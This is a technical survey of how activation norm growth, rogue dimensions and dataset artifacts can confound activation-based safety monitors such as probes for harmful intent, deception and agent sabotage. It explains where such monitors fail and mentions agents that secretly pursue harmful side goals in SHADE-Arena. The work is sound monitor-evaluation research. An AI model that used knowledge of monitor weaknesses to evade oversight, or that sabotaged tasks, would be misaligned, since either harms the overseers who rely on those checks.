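# Activation norms and anisotropy as confounds in safety monitors for language models

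## What activation monitors read, and how vector geometry can mislead them

An activation monitor scores a language model's behavior, or a user's request, from the vectors that the model computes internally. Most other monitors use a second language model to classify the text of a conversation. Activation monitors need far less computation, because the monitored model has already computed the vectors and the monitor adds only a small calculation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The best were nearly as accurate as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work contributed to monitors that Google runs on Gemini. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to recognize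 statements that a model believes to be false, then used them to catch AI agents sabotaging their tasks.

These vectors reflect more than the behavior of interest. Their length usually changes with depth in the model, and a few coordinates or directions can account for most of the variation among them. A score based on distances, angles or variances may therefore track the layer, the position in the text or the length of the vector, and still look like evidence about deception or harm. Telling whether a score reflects the behavior or one of these other properties requires knowing how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes its vectors.

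### A running sum, normalized before each layer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of d numbers; d is 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. In the common "pre-norm" design, one step has the form

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(LN(h(l)))

where h(l) is the vector entering the step, LN is a normalization and f is the layer's own computation. A full layer takes two such steps, one for attention, which moves information between token positions, and one for a feed-forward network, which treats each position separately. Unrolled, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus all the updates so far.

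Such sums tend to get longer. If L updates each had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions, the expected squared length of their sum would be L, so the length would grow roughly as √L. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives this derivation and adds that later layers must then write larger updates to have much effect, which increases the length further. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a vector added at one layer does not simply pass through later layers unchanged, because each later f is nonlinear and computes its update from the altered input. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction found at one layer has the same meaning at another.

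LayerNorm, the older of the two usual normalizations, acts on one vector at a time:

LN(u) = γ ⊙ (u − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of u, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains that this operation removes the component of u along the all-ones vector, rescales the remainder to length √d, then multiplies by γ and adds β. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the first step and has no β, so it computes γ ⊙ √d·u/‖u‖. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the vectors had, on average, almost no component along the all-ones direction, so the difference between the two normalizations matters little here.

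Replacing u with 10u leaves the result of both formulas unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. A pre-norm layer therefore responds to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains that, as a consequence, a coordinate can grow very large without much altering what the next block computes. An external monitor usually reads h(l) without normalizing it, so the length that the next layer divides out can dominate the monitor's measurements.

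Length still affects the model's computation in one respect, because an update of a given size turns a longer stream less. An update of length 1, at right angles to the stream, turns a stream of length 10 by almost 6 degrees but a stream of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats the resulting imbalance between layers as a defect and redesigns the network to remove it. Consistent with this, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the updates shrink sharply relative to the stream near the middle of the model and stay small until the last few layers.

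*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) offers partial evidence on how much the extra length disturbs a trained detector. It uses a probe that predicts how far apart two words sit in a sentence's grammatical tree from the difference between their vectors. The shift β cancels in that difference, and the probe's matrix can absorb both γ and the subtraction of the mean. It cannot absorb the division by σ, because σ changes from token to token and the matrix is fixed. Even so, normalization barely mattered on GPT-2, where the best probe recovered 77.55% of the grammatical links from raw vectors and 77.41% from normalized ones, with noticeable gaps only at the deepest layers. Supervised training within one layer therefore seems to cope with varying length fairly well, but methods without labels have less protection against it.

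### Four kinds of monitor

The most common monitor is the supervised linear probe,

s(h) = w·h + b

which raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold τ. Labelled examples determine w and b, often through logistic regression. A cheaper recipe sets w to the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation of the harmful or deceptive class minus the average of the other. Practice varies in which tokens enter the score: the basic linear probe of Kramár and colleagues averages over the whole prompt, while that of Hollinsworth and colleagues uses a single token near the end.

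Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a direction without labels. It picks the unit vector along which the activations vary most,

v = argmax Var(v·h) over all v with ‖v‖ = 1, with score s(h) = v·(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average activation. This v is the first principal component, PC1; each further component maximizes the remaining variance at right angles to those before it. A researcher then checks whether the score lines up with some behavior. Nothing in the procedure steers v toward that behavior.

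An anomaly detector needs only normal examples. It fits a probability distribution p to some summary g of their activations and scores a new input by how improbable it is:

s(h) = −log p(g(h))

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses an angle to a reference direction as g and fits a bell curve to its values on 200 safe prompts. If g is instead the whole vector and p is a multivariate bell curve, ranking inputs by s is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in units set by the data's covariance. Both methods flag unusual inputs, which need not be harmful.

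The fourth kind rests on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of active "features" out of a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + Σ aᵢφᵢ, with score s(h) = Σ wᵢaᵢ

Each φᵢ is a direction, each aᵢ is that direction's strength on this input, and c is a constant vector. The monitor may use one feature or a weighted combination of several. Tillman and Mossing compared a probe on such features with ordinary linear probes as safety monitors for a version of GPT-4o. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) builds on their work.

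Researchers most often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a harmful side goal, the best probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues reached 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor given only the agent's actions.

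A deployed monitor also needs a low false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce ten thousand false alarms. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at that rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared two ways of fitting a direction on 12 small models. Their AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975, but at 1% false positives they caught 80% and 71% of harmful prompts. A published safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30%.

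### Distances, angles and a shared offset

Euclidean distance, ‖a − b‖, depends on both the direction and the length of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 10 and 100 are 90 apart, while two vectors of length 10 at right angles are only about 14 apart. Clustering methods such as k-means use this distance to assign each vector to the nearest group center, so they can group raw activations by length rather than by meaning.

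Cosine similarity, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), removes the effect of vector length, but it can mislead when the vectors are anisotropic, meaning unevenly spread across directions. If they were evenly spread, randomly paired tokens would have an average cosine near 0. In an anisotropic space the average can be well above 0, so a high cosine between two tokens is weak evidence that they are especially similar. Anisotropy can come from one oversized coordinate (a rogue dimension or, in the extreme, a massive activation) or from an offset that all the vectors share.

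Suppose every activation at one layer has the form m + x, where m is the same for all inputs and x varies between them. A linear probe can compensate for m, because m only shifts the score w·(m + x) + b by the constant w·m, which the bias b can absorb. The offset also cancels in a difference of means and in the Euclidean distance between two activations, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. But it can greatly change cosine similarity. Let m have length 10, and let x and y be unit vectors at right angles to m and to each other. The cosine between x and y is 0, but the cosine between m + x and m + y is 100/101, or about 0.99. The offset also distorts PCA if the average isn't subtracted, because the leading direction then points roughly along m. Even for a linear probe, the offset is harmless only while it is constant. If an analysis pools layers or token positions with different offsets,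 m indicates which layer or position each vector came from.

### What makes a property a confound

A property Z, such as layer, token position or vector length, confounds a monitor when two conditions hold together. Changing Z would move the score even if the behavior stayed the same, and Z differs between the groups that the evaluation compares. Often the way someone assembled the data secures the second condition:

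behavior label ← source of the data → Z → activation → score

The label and the score are then correlated even though the behavior does not affect the score. If Z varies equally in both groups, it adds noise to the score and lowers accuracy but does not create a false signal. The behavior can also change Z itself, for instance if lies tend to be longer than honest answers. Text length is then a real but unreliable clue, and a detector that relies on it will miss short lies.

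In Llorente-Saguer's study of harmful intent, the harmful prompts, from a collection called AdvBench, all ended in a full stop, while most of the harmless ones, from a collection called Alpaca, did not. A rule that checked the last character would have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation before extracting activations. That kind of cleaning doesn't remove subtler differences between collections. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe on an early layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643 but separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was largely detecting topic. A probe on a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts much better, with an AUROC of 0.933, but a threshold meant to flag 1% of one harmless collection flagged 26% of another.

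### Three errors

One error is to compare raw quantities across layers. Distances between class averages, projections onto a direction and variances all scale with the activation norm. Over the five layers examined in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the mean norm grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J and 8.8-fold in a Llama model. If the angle between two classes stayed the same over those Llama layers while the norms grew, the distance between the class averages would rise almost ninefold and the variances about 77-fold, with no gain in separability. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores within a layer. Software can also introduce a jump in scale between layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that in common Hugging Face code for Qwen2 and Llama models, the last entry in the list of hidden states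 has already passed through the final normalization, while the entries between the embedding and the last one are raw.

*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) found across 16 models that the learned gain γ grows and rotates with depth, so a vector may still carry information about its layer even after its norm is divided out. For their largest probe, which combines six layers, Hollinsworth and colleagues corrected for scale beforehand by subtracting each layer's mean and dividing by that layer's typical size.

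Even within a single layer, one high-variance direction can mislead an analysis. If 999 of 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 100, that one coordinate holds about 91% of the total variance, and PC1 will point almost exactly along it, whatever it encodes. Such a direction can have little to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer found that PC1 of harmless prompts lay about 82 degrees from the harm direction and ranked prompts with an AUROC of only 0.665. Labels help, but a high-variance coordinate can still distort the difference of means. With 100 examples per class, chance alone gives the coordinate in the example a gap of around 14 between class averages, enough to swamp a real gap of 1 in another coordinate. Logistic regression can learn to give the high-variance coordinate little weight if it has enough data.

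The remaining error is to credit a probe with detecting a behavior when the norm, the text length or some other surface property would have predicted the label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on data where every true answer came from the default assistant prompt and every false one from a prompt setting up a persona that states falsehoods, so the prompt alone predicted the label. The fix was to put honest and false replies under the same persona. Probes for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that someone is testing it, failed similarly in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026). The probes classified over 94% of deployment prompts written in a benchmark's format as tests, until training on paired examples separated format from context. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced the labels in their training set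 of 163,016 transcripts and controlled for text length and number of messages, which removes two of the easier shortcuts.

Comparing probes trained on raw activations, on activations scaled to unit length, and on the norm alone directly tests whether vector length explains a probe's success. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, made this comparison on seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The unit-length probes performed nearly as well as the raw ones, and the norm-only probes stayed near chance, which is good evidence that norm does not explain those probes' success. The result may not hold for deception or sabotage. The comparison also cannot rule out the full stop or the persona prompt as confounds, because a unit-length vector can encode either of them in its direction.

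## GPT-2 XL: how activation norms grow from layer to layer

The finding that activation norms grow exponentially with depth comes from Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner, who reported in 2023 that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by a nearly constant percentage at each layer. Later work confirms that norm growth is common, but the rate varies considerably between architectures and between parts of the same model. Most of the steep growth develops only during training.

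### The measurements

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and represents each token by 1,600 numbers. Heimersheim and Turner had GPT-4 write dozens of passages resembling GPT-2's training text, added a few of their own, and recorded the norm of the stream at every layer and at every token position except the first. On a logarithmic scale the norms rose along a nearly straight line. Between layers 5 and 41 they grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, which compounds to

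1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9

in norm and about 24 in squared norm. At that rate the norm doubles roughly every 16 layers, as do distances between vectors if their angles stay fixed.

Some of the plots show the standard deviation of a vector's coordinates instead of its norm. TransformerLens, the software library used for the analysis, rewrites a model's weights so that each vector's coordinates average to zero, without changing the model's output. For vectors with 1600 coordinates, the norm is then √1600 = 40 times the standard deviation, so the two curves have the same shape.

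Heimersheim and Turner also measured other models. In GPT-2 small and a distilled version of it, the norm grew faster than exponentially. In most of the others, including Meta's OPT models, it grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In some EleutherAI models, it fell in the last layers. The 4.5% figure therefore describes only the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, and there is no reason in the original data to expect it elsewhere.

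### What exponential growth requires

Suppose a layer adds an update whose length is r times that of the stream, at an angle θ to it. The stream's length then changes by the factor

‖h(l+1)‖ / ‖h(l)‖ = √(1 + 2r·cos θ + r²)

If the updates all have the same length c and each is at right angles to the residual stream, the squared norm rises by c² per layer, which gives the square-root growth described earlier. If the stream starts with negligible length, its norm would then grow by a factor of √(41/5) ≈ 2.9 between layers 5 and 41. If updates of constant length all point the same way, the norm would grow linearly, by a factor of 41/5 = 8.2. The measured factor of 4.9 lies between these, so it is not enough on its own to establish that growth is exponential.

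In GPT-2 XL, the factor by which the activation norm grew per layer stayed close to 1.045. Under square-root growth, it would have fallen from about 1.095 at layer 5 to 1.012 at layer 41, and under linear growth from 1.20 to about 1.025. If r and θ are roughly steady, a near-constant factor requires the updates to lengthen in proportion to the stream's norm.

To lengthen the residual stream by 4.5%, an update pointing along the stream needs 4.5% of the stream's length, whereas one at right angles needs √(1.045² − 1), or about 30%. Heimersheim and Turner found that adding the updates as if they were uncorrelated with the stream gave much less growth than they observed, so the updates in GPT-2 XL must point partly along the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes the same effect in general terms, with a layer that writes along the stream acting like a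 multiplier on it and these multipliers compounding from layer to layer.

### Which weights cause it

Proportional updates are puzzling in a pre-norm model because normalization removes the stream's length before the layer computes its update. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers might have larger weights, or some property that survives normalization might increase with depth and make the outputs larger. Their example of such a property was the number of distinct features a vector carries. Two vectors can have the same norm while one activates a single neuron in the next layer and the other activates two.

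To separate these possibilities, they estimated how strongly each layer would respond to inputs that do not change with depth. For attention, they computed the Frobenius norms of the matrices that determine what each of a layer's 25 attention heads writes into the stream. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and it indicates how long the matrix's output is for a typical random input. These norms grew at about the same exponential rate as the attention outputs, which supports the explanation from larger weights. The match is imperfect, though. With random inputs, the summed output of all the heads was five times as long as the real output, and the real attention outputs fell below the exponential trend from about layer 30.

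For the feed-forward networks, Heimersheim and Turner used random vectors with mean 0 and variance 1. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as in normal operation, which again suggests that the weights cause the growth. But the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real activations did and produced outputs with much larger norms, so they did not represent the residual stream well. The norms of the individual weight matrices did not grow at the expected rate, but the fraction of active neurons grew exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20. Heimersheim and Turner concluded that much of the growth comes from the weights, but they did not fully understand how.

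γ, the learned gain of the normalization, may explain part of the growth. TransformerLens folds γ into the next weight matrix, so a matrix that seems to grow with depth may do so because of γ. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* considers γ the likely source, since training usually penalizes large weights. Training often exempts γ from that penalty, as Heimersheim and Turner noted in a later correction, so γ can grow without a direct penalty.

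### Why a model might learn to do this

Heimersheim and Turner favored the explanation that a transformer can outweigh old information more easily than it can delete it. To delete a feature v from the residual stream, a layer would have to write −v at exactly the right length. But the layer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, in which v is divided by the stream's current scale, so it would have to predict that scale. Writing new features slightly larger than the old ones is easier. A feature that nothing reinforces then makes up a steadily smaller share of the stream, and over the 36 layers that share falls to about a fifth of its initial value.

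Equivalently, we can divide every vector by its norm. At each layer, the existing contents are then multiplied by 1/1.045, or about 0.957, and the layer adds its own contribution. Because the next layer depends mostly on the direction of its input, growth in the raw stream gradually reduces the influence of earlier contents.

Joseph Miller tested a related prediction by letting each layer of GPT-2 XL read only the outputs of a fixed number of preceding layers. The model's prediction loss was almost 9 with the shortest window and fell towards its normal 3.14 as the window lengthened, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. Older outputs therefore seem to matter less. However, early layers have few predecessors, so a longer window leaves more of them unaffected, and some of the improvement would occur even if old and recent outputs were equally important. Even without this flaw, the test would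 not show that norm growth causes older outputs to matter less.

The first token is an exception that fits the account fairly well. GPT-2 XL's software places an end-of-text marker there, and its norm rises far above the others, levels off, and then declines from about layer 35. Padding tokens, which fill out short inputs, follow a similar curve. Heimersheim and Turner pointed out that these positions receive no information from other tokens, so their vectors are nearly the same for every input. A model could therefore learn their scale and cancel their contents accurately. This would explain why the norm can fall at these positions, but its large size needs a separate explanation.

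The EleutherAI models are harder to explain because their norms fell for ordinary tokens too. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that these models might predict the normalization scale well enough to delete some features. Another researcher noted that the norms fell only in the last two layers and that the Pythia models, one of the EleutherAI families, use a different tokenizer from GPT-2. On this view, the decline reflects how the final layers prepare the output vocabulary. Little evidence supports either explanation.

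Researchers who discussed the result also offered rival explanations for the growth. One argued that a long chain of transformations amplifies or shrinks its inputs exponentially, for the same reason that training gradients explode or vanish. Heimersheim replied that every layer of a pre-norm model has a direct path to the output, which should prevent vanishing gradients, and that a training problem would probably not produce such a clean curve. The first commenter conceded that activations can diverge exponentially without their norms growing. Another commenter suggested that training changes the last layers most and so leaves them with the largest weights. This commenter admitted that a toy simulation offered in support did not produce exponential growth, but did not trust the simulation enough to give up the argument.

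Another proposal was that longer vectors let layers select among more nearly perpendicular directions. If so, dividing attention among more heads, each with fewer dimensions, should increase growth per layer. Nobody in the discussion tested this. The burying account remains plausible, but its proponents presented it as a guess, and the measurements of GPT-2 XL do not rule out every alternative.

### Later measurements

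*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) used far more text, 4,800 web documents or about two million tokens. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers changed the norm a lot and turned the stream by almost 90 degrees. The middle layers changed the norm little and turned the stream by small, similar angles. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models behaved broadly the same way, although OPT's last layer turned the stream less and its last few layers all seemed to differ from the middle ones. For about 0.4% of tokens in Pythia-410m, the stream stopped turning early. The ones that Liu and colleagues inspected were the first tokens of documents, which Heimersheim and Turner had excluded.

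A norm that changes "little" per layer can still grow a lot overall, as it does in GPT-2 XL at 4.5% per layer. For Pythia, Liu and colleagues idealized the typical path as a turn of 0.45 radians, about 26 degrees, at each of 22 middle steps. Turning the stream that far with updates at right angles to it would lengthen it by 11% per step, or tenfold over all 22. If the norm hardly changed, the updates must have pointed partly against the stream. So at least some pre-norm models seem to remove existing contents throughout their middle layers, which weakens the claim that cancellation is too difficult to be useful.

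*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm grew 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyzed. It also reports a linear model fitted to how activations change from one layer to the next. When the inputs included the logarithm of the norm, the fitted model had a component that grew by a factor of 1.137 per layer in GPT-2 small, compared with a measured factor of 1.111. The fitted and measured factors were 1.291 and 1.326 for Qwen, and 1.107 and 1.077 for Gemma. Each pair agrees to within 3%, which is some support for treating growth as a steady process, though the growth rates agree less closely (13.7% per layer fitted against 11.1% measured in GPT-2 small).

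In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed pre-norm models, assuming that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed. They derived that the variance σ² of an activation vector's coordinates grows roughly as a product of factors 1 + 1/σ, one for each earlier layer, which puts its growth somewhere between linear and exponential in depth. With the unknown constants set to 1, each layer adds σ to σ², so σ rises by about ½ per layer and the norm grows linearly. Exponential growth in variance is an upper limit in this analysis, although the paper's summary presents it as normal for pre-norm models.

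The steeper growth in norms seems to come from training. In a 130-million-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, variance in the deep layers began to climb after about 2,000 steps and reached about 175 in the last layer. Starting with smaller weights did not prevent this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, likewise found that variance in a pre-norm model rose about linearly with depth before training and exponentially afterwards. Linear growth in variance means that the norm grows as the square root of depth, as it would if the layers' updates were unrelated.

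Total depth also matters. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-norm models of equal width but different depths and found higher variance in the last layer of the deeper ones, though these also had more parameters.

### How the architecture changes the profile

How far the norm can grow depends largely on where the model applies normalization. In the designs below, f is an attention or feed-forward computation, l is the layer number, and Norm rescales a vector to length 1.

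| Design | One step | Norm over depth |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | h ← LN(h + f(h)) | Roughly constant |
| Pre-norm | h ← h + f(LN(h)) | About √l before training, often near-exponential after it |
| LayerNorm Scaling | h ← h + f(LN(h)/√l) | Slower than linear, in theory |
| Peri-LN | h ← h + LN(f(LN(h))) | About √l for unrelated updates, at most linear |
| nGPT | h ← Norm(h + α ⊙ (Norm(f(h)) − h)) | Exactly 1 |

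Post-norm was the original transformer design, and BERT uses it. It normalizes the stream itself at the end of each step, so length cannot accumulate. Kim and colleagues confirmed this in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, where the variance stayed roughly constant across layers and throughout training. Deep post-norm networks are harder to train, so most later models, including Llama and Qwen, normalize the input to each computation instead.

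Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy for pre-norm models. It divides the normalized input of layer l by √l, which shrinks what later layers add. In the 130-million-parameter model, the last layer's variance was about 25, compared with 175 in the ordinary version, which makes the norm about 2.6 times smaller. Prediction loss was also lower in a 7-billion-parameter model, at 2.50 rather than 2.69. Sun and colleagues found that removing a deep layer did more damage in a scaled model, and inferred that deep layers contribute more there. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) disputes this inference, reporting that, on its own metrics, scaling brought no discernible gain in the use of later layers and instead moved computation to earlier ones. The reason scaling helps is therefore less well established than the reduction in norm.

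Peri-LN normalizes both the input and the output of each computation, so the output normalization limits the length of each update, however large the weights inside f become. If all updates had the same length and were unrelated to the stream, variance would rise by a fixed amount per layer, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues observed. If they instead all pointed the same way, the norm would grow linearly and the variance quadratically. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that growth in a Peri-LN model cannot exceed these rates, whereas pre-norm models have no such limit.

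However, the output normalization has its own learned gain. Kim and colleagues found that this gain started near 1 and gradually came to vary with depth, so updates from different layers can differ in length. Activation norms in a Peri-LN model can still vary markedly with depth, and a limit that rises linearly with depth allows considerable growth.

Google's Gemma models show this change of design. The first Gemma was a plain pre-norm model, while Gemma 2, 3 and 4 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer (*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, 2026). The 1.5-fold growth in Gemma-2-2B is about a third of that in GPT-2 small or Qwen3-8B, which fits the extra normalization, but these models differ in many other ways. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) made a more direct comparison, though only for the first token, and found that its norm spiked when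 the output normalizations were removed from a Gemma 3-style design. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also normalizes its sublayer outputs.

nGPT removes norm growth altogether. *nGPT* (2024) introduced a transformer whose hidden states, embeddings and weight vectors all have length 1. Each step moves the stream part of the way towards the new output and then rescales it. If every entry of α had the same value a, the step before rescaling would be (1 − a)h + a·Norm(f(h)), so the existing contents would shrink explicitly. A pre-norm model achieves the same kind of forgetting by letting the stream grow. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, scaled the approach to models with 30 billion parameters, which needed about half as many training tokens as an unnormalized version to reach the same loss. In such a model the norm carries no information about the layer,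 but the direction still can.

No design has replaced the others. In an experiment by Srivastava and Kanan with networks of up to 512 layers, post-norm training failed at 192 layers and above, and Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers, although they do the least to limit their norms.

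## BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet: a few dimensions that dominate similarity

Scaling every activation to the same length removes the effect of norm growth, but the scaled vectors can still crowd into a narrow range of directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this crowding in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The measure is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, computed separately for each layer:

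A = average of cos(h(x), h(y)) over random pairs x, y

A would be near 0 if the vectors were evenly spread. In the 12-layer GPT-2, it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose steeply, and in the last layer almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1. BERT and ELMo also tended to be more anisotropic in their upper layers, although BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, was not anisotropic.

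What a cosine means depends on A. Suppose the vectors for one word in two different sentences have a cosine of 0.95. If A is 0, the model represents the word almost identically in both sentences, but if A is 0.99, the two vectors are less alike than those of two random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's A from the similarities measured there. Likewise, if a monitor scores prompts by their cosine with some "harm" direction, a score of 0.9 is hard to interpret until we know what ordinary prompts score at that layer.

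Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to representing words in context, or at least a by-product of it. Later researchers disputed both this claim and whether the crowding involves the whole space. The early studies used models from 2018 and 2019, so their exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but the distinctions that came out of the argument still apply.

### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

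Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ cᵢ(u, v), where cᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

The contribution of coordinate i to A is the average of cᵢ over random pairs, and these contributions add up to A. In a model with 768 coordinates, equal contributions would each be about 0.13% of A.

They passed an 85,000-token sample of English Wikipedia through BERT, RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), GPT-2 and XLNet, in sequences of 128 tokens. All four models have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They drew 500,000 random token pairs from the resulting vectors. They also removed the coordinate with the largest contribution, recomputed every cosine, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. This gives the proportion of variance in the original cosines that the other 767 coordinates can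 explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine, A | Share of A from the top coordinate | Variance explained without that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 30.8% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 2.8% |

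In XLNet's layers 10 and 11, a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of the expected similarity. In XLNet's layer 12 and BERT's layer 11, removing one coordinate almost completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. No coordinate dominated in Word2Vec or GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The average cosine was only 0.13 in Word2Vec and 0.10 in GloVe, and the top coordinate supplied 3% and 10% of it, respectively.

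Timkey and van Schijndel called the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. When they removed the top five from each layer, A stayed below 0.25 in every layer of every model. They concluded that the narrow cone of vectors is an artifact of cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates, not a property of the space as a whole. Their results for removing several coordinates deserve some caution, because their tables give identical explained variances for three and five removed coordinates in all four transformers, which looks like an error. The single-coordinate results do not depend on those figures.

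Norm growth cannot be the main cause, at least in BERT, whose post-norm design prevents it. One coordinate still dominated BERT's upper layers.

### A large mean and a large variance

A coordinate can dominate the average cosine without determining which tokens look similar. If its value is the same for every token, it raises the average cosine, like the shared offset described earlier, but all the differences between pairs come from the rest of the vector. If instead the coordinate is +10 for half the tokens and −10 for the others, and the rest of each vector has length 1, the average cosine is about 0, so Ethayarajh's measure shows no anisotropy. Yet every pair has a cosine near +1 if the signs match and near −1 if they don't.

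GPT-2's last layer was closer to the first case. Its top coordinate supplied 76% of the average cosine, but the remaining coordinates still explained 82% of the variance. XLNet's last layer had both problems. Its top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the other 767 averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the top coordinate had been 180 for every token, it would have contributed 180² = 32,400 to each vector's squared length, the others together would have contributed only about 460, and the average cosine would have been about 0.99. The measured average was 0.884, so the top coordinate must have been far from 180 for some tokens. Because of this variation, it dominated the comparisons as well as the average.

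Whether a coordinate has a large mean or a high variance affects which monitors are at risk. Subtracting the mean doesn't change a coordinate's variance. Euclidean distance and PCA already cancel a constant offset, so only the variance can distort them. Timkey and van Schijndel's results for Euclidean distance fit this. In BERT's layer 11, distances computed without the highest-variance coordinate still explained 43% of the variance in the original distances, compared with 4.6% for cosines. In GPT-2, distances computed this way explained at least 90% in every layer.

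The rogue coordinates mostly tracked surface properties. Their values differed sharply for full stops, for the first token of the input, or for both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while pairs of tokens elsewhere averaged 0.623. A score that depends heavily on such a coordinate could separate two sets of prompts by their punctuation. Llorente-Saguer removed this risk by stripping final full stops.

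### Similarity, behavior and human judgment

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the few coordinates that dominate similarity also have the most influence on the model's predictions. In each of the last four layers, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over 10,000 word predictions. This divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

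The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity affected the models' predictions far less than their share of the cosine would suggest, though they often mattered more than ordinary coordinates. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing them barely changed the predictions. This can happen if a coordinate adds nearly the same amount to every candidate word's score, because the softmax that turns scores into probabilities ignores a constant added to all of them. The mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer.

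The other test compared the models' word similarities with human ratings. Timkey and van Schijndel took 4,577 word pairs from four published sets of ratings, averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, and ranked the pairs by cosine. They then ranked the pairs again after standardizing the vectors so that every coordinate had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardizing improved agreement with the human ratings in every model and layer except BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates have exceptionally high variance.

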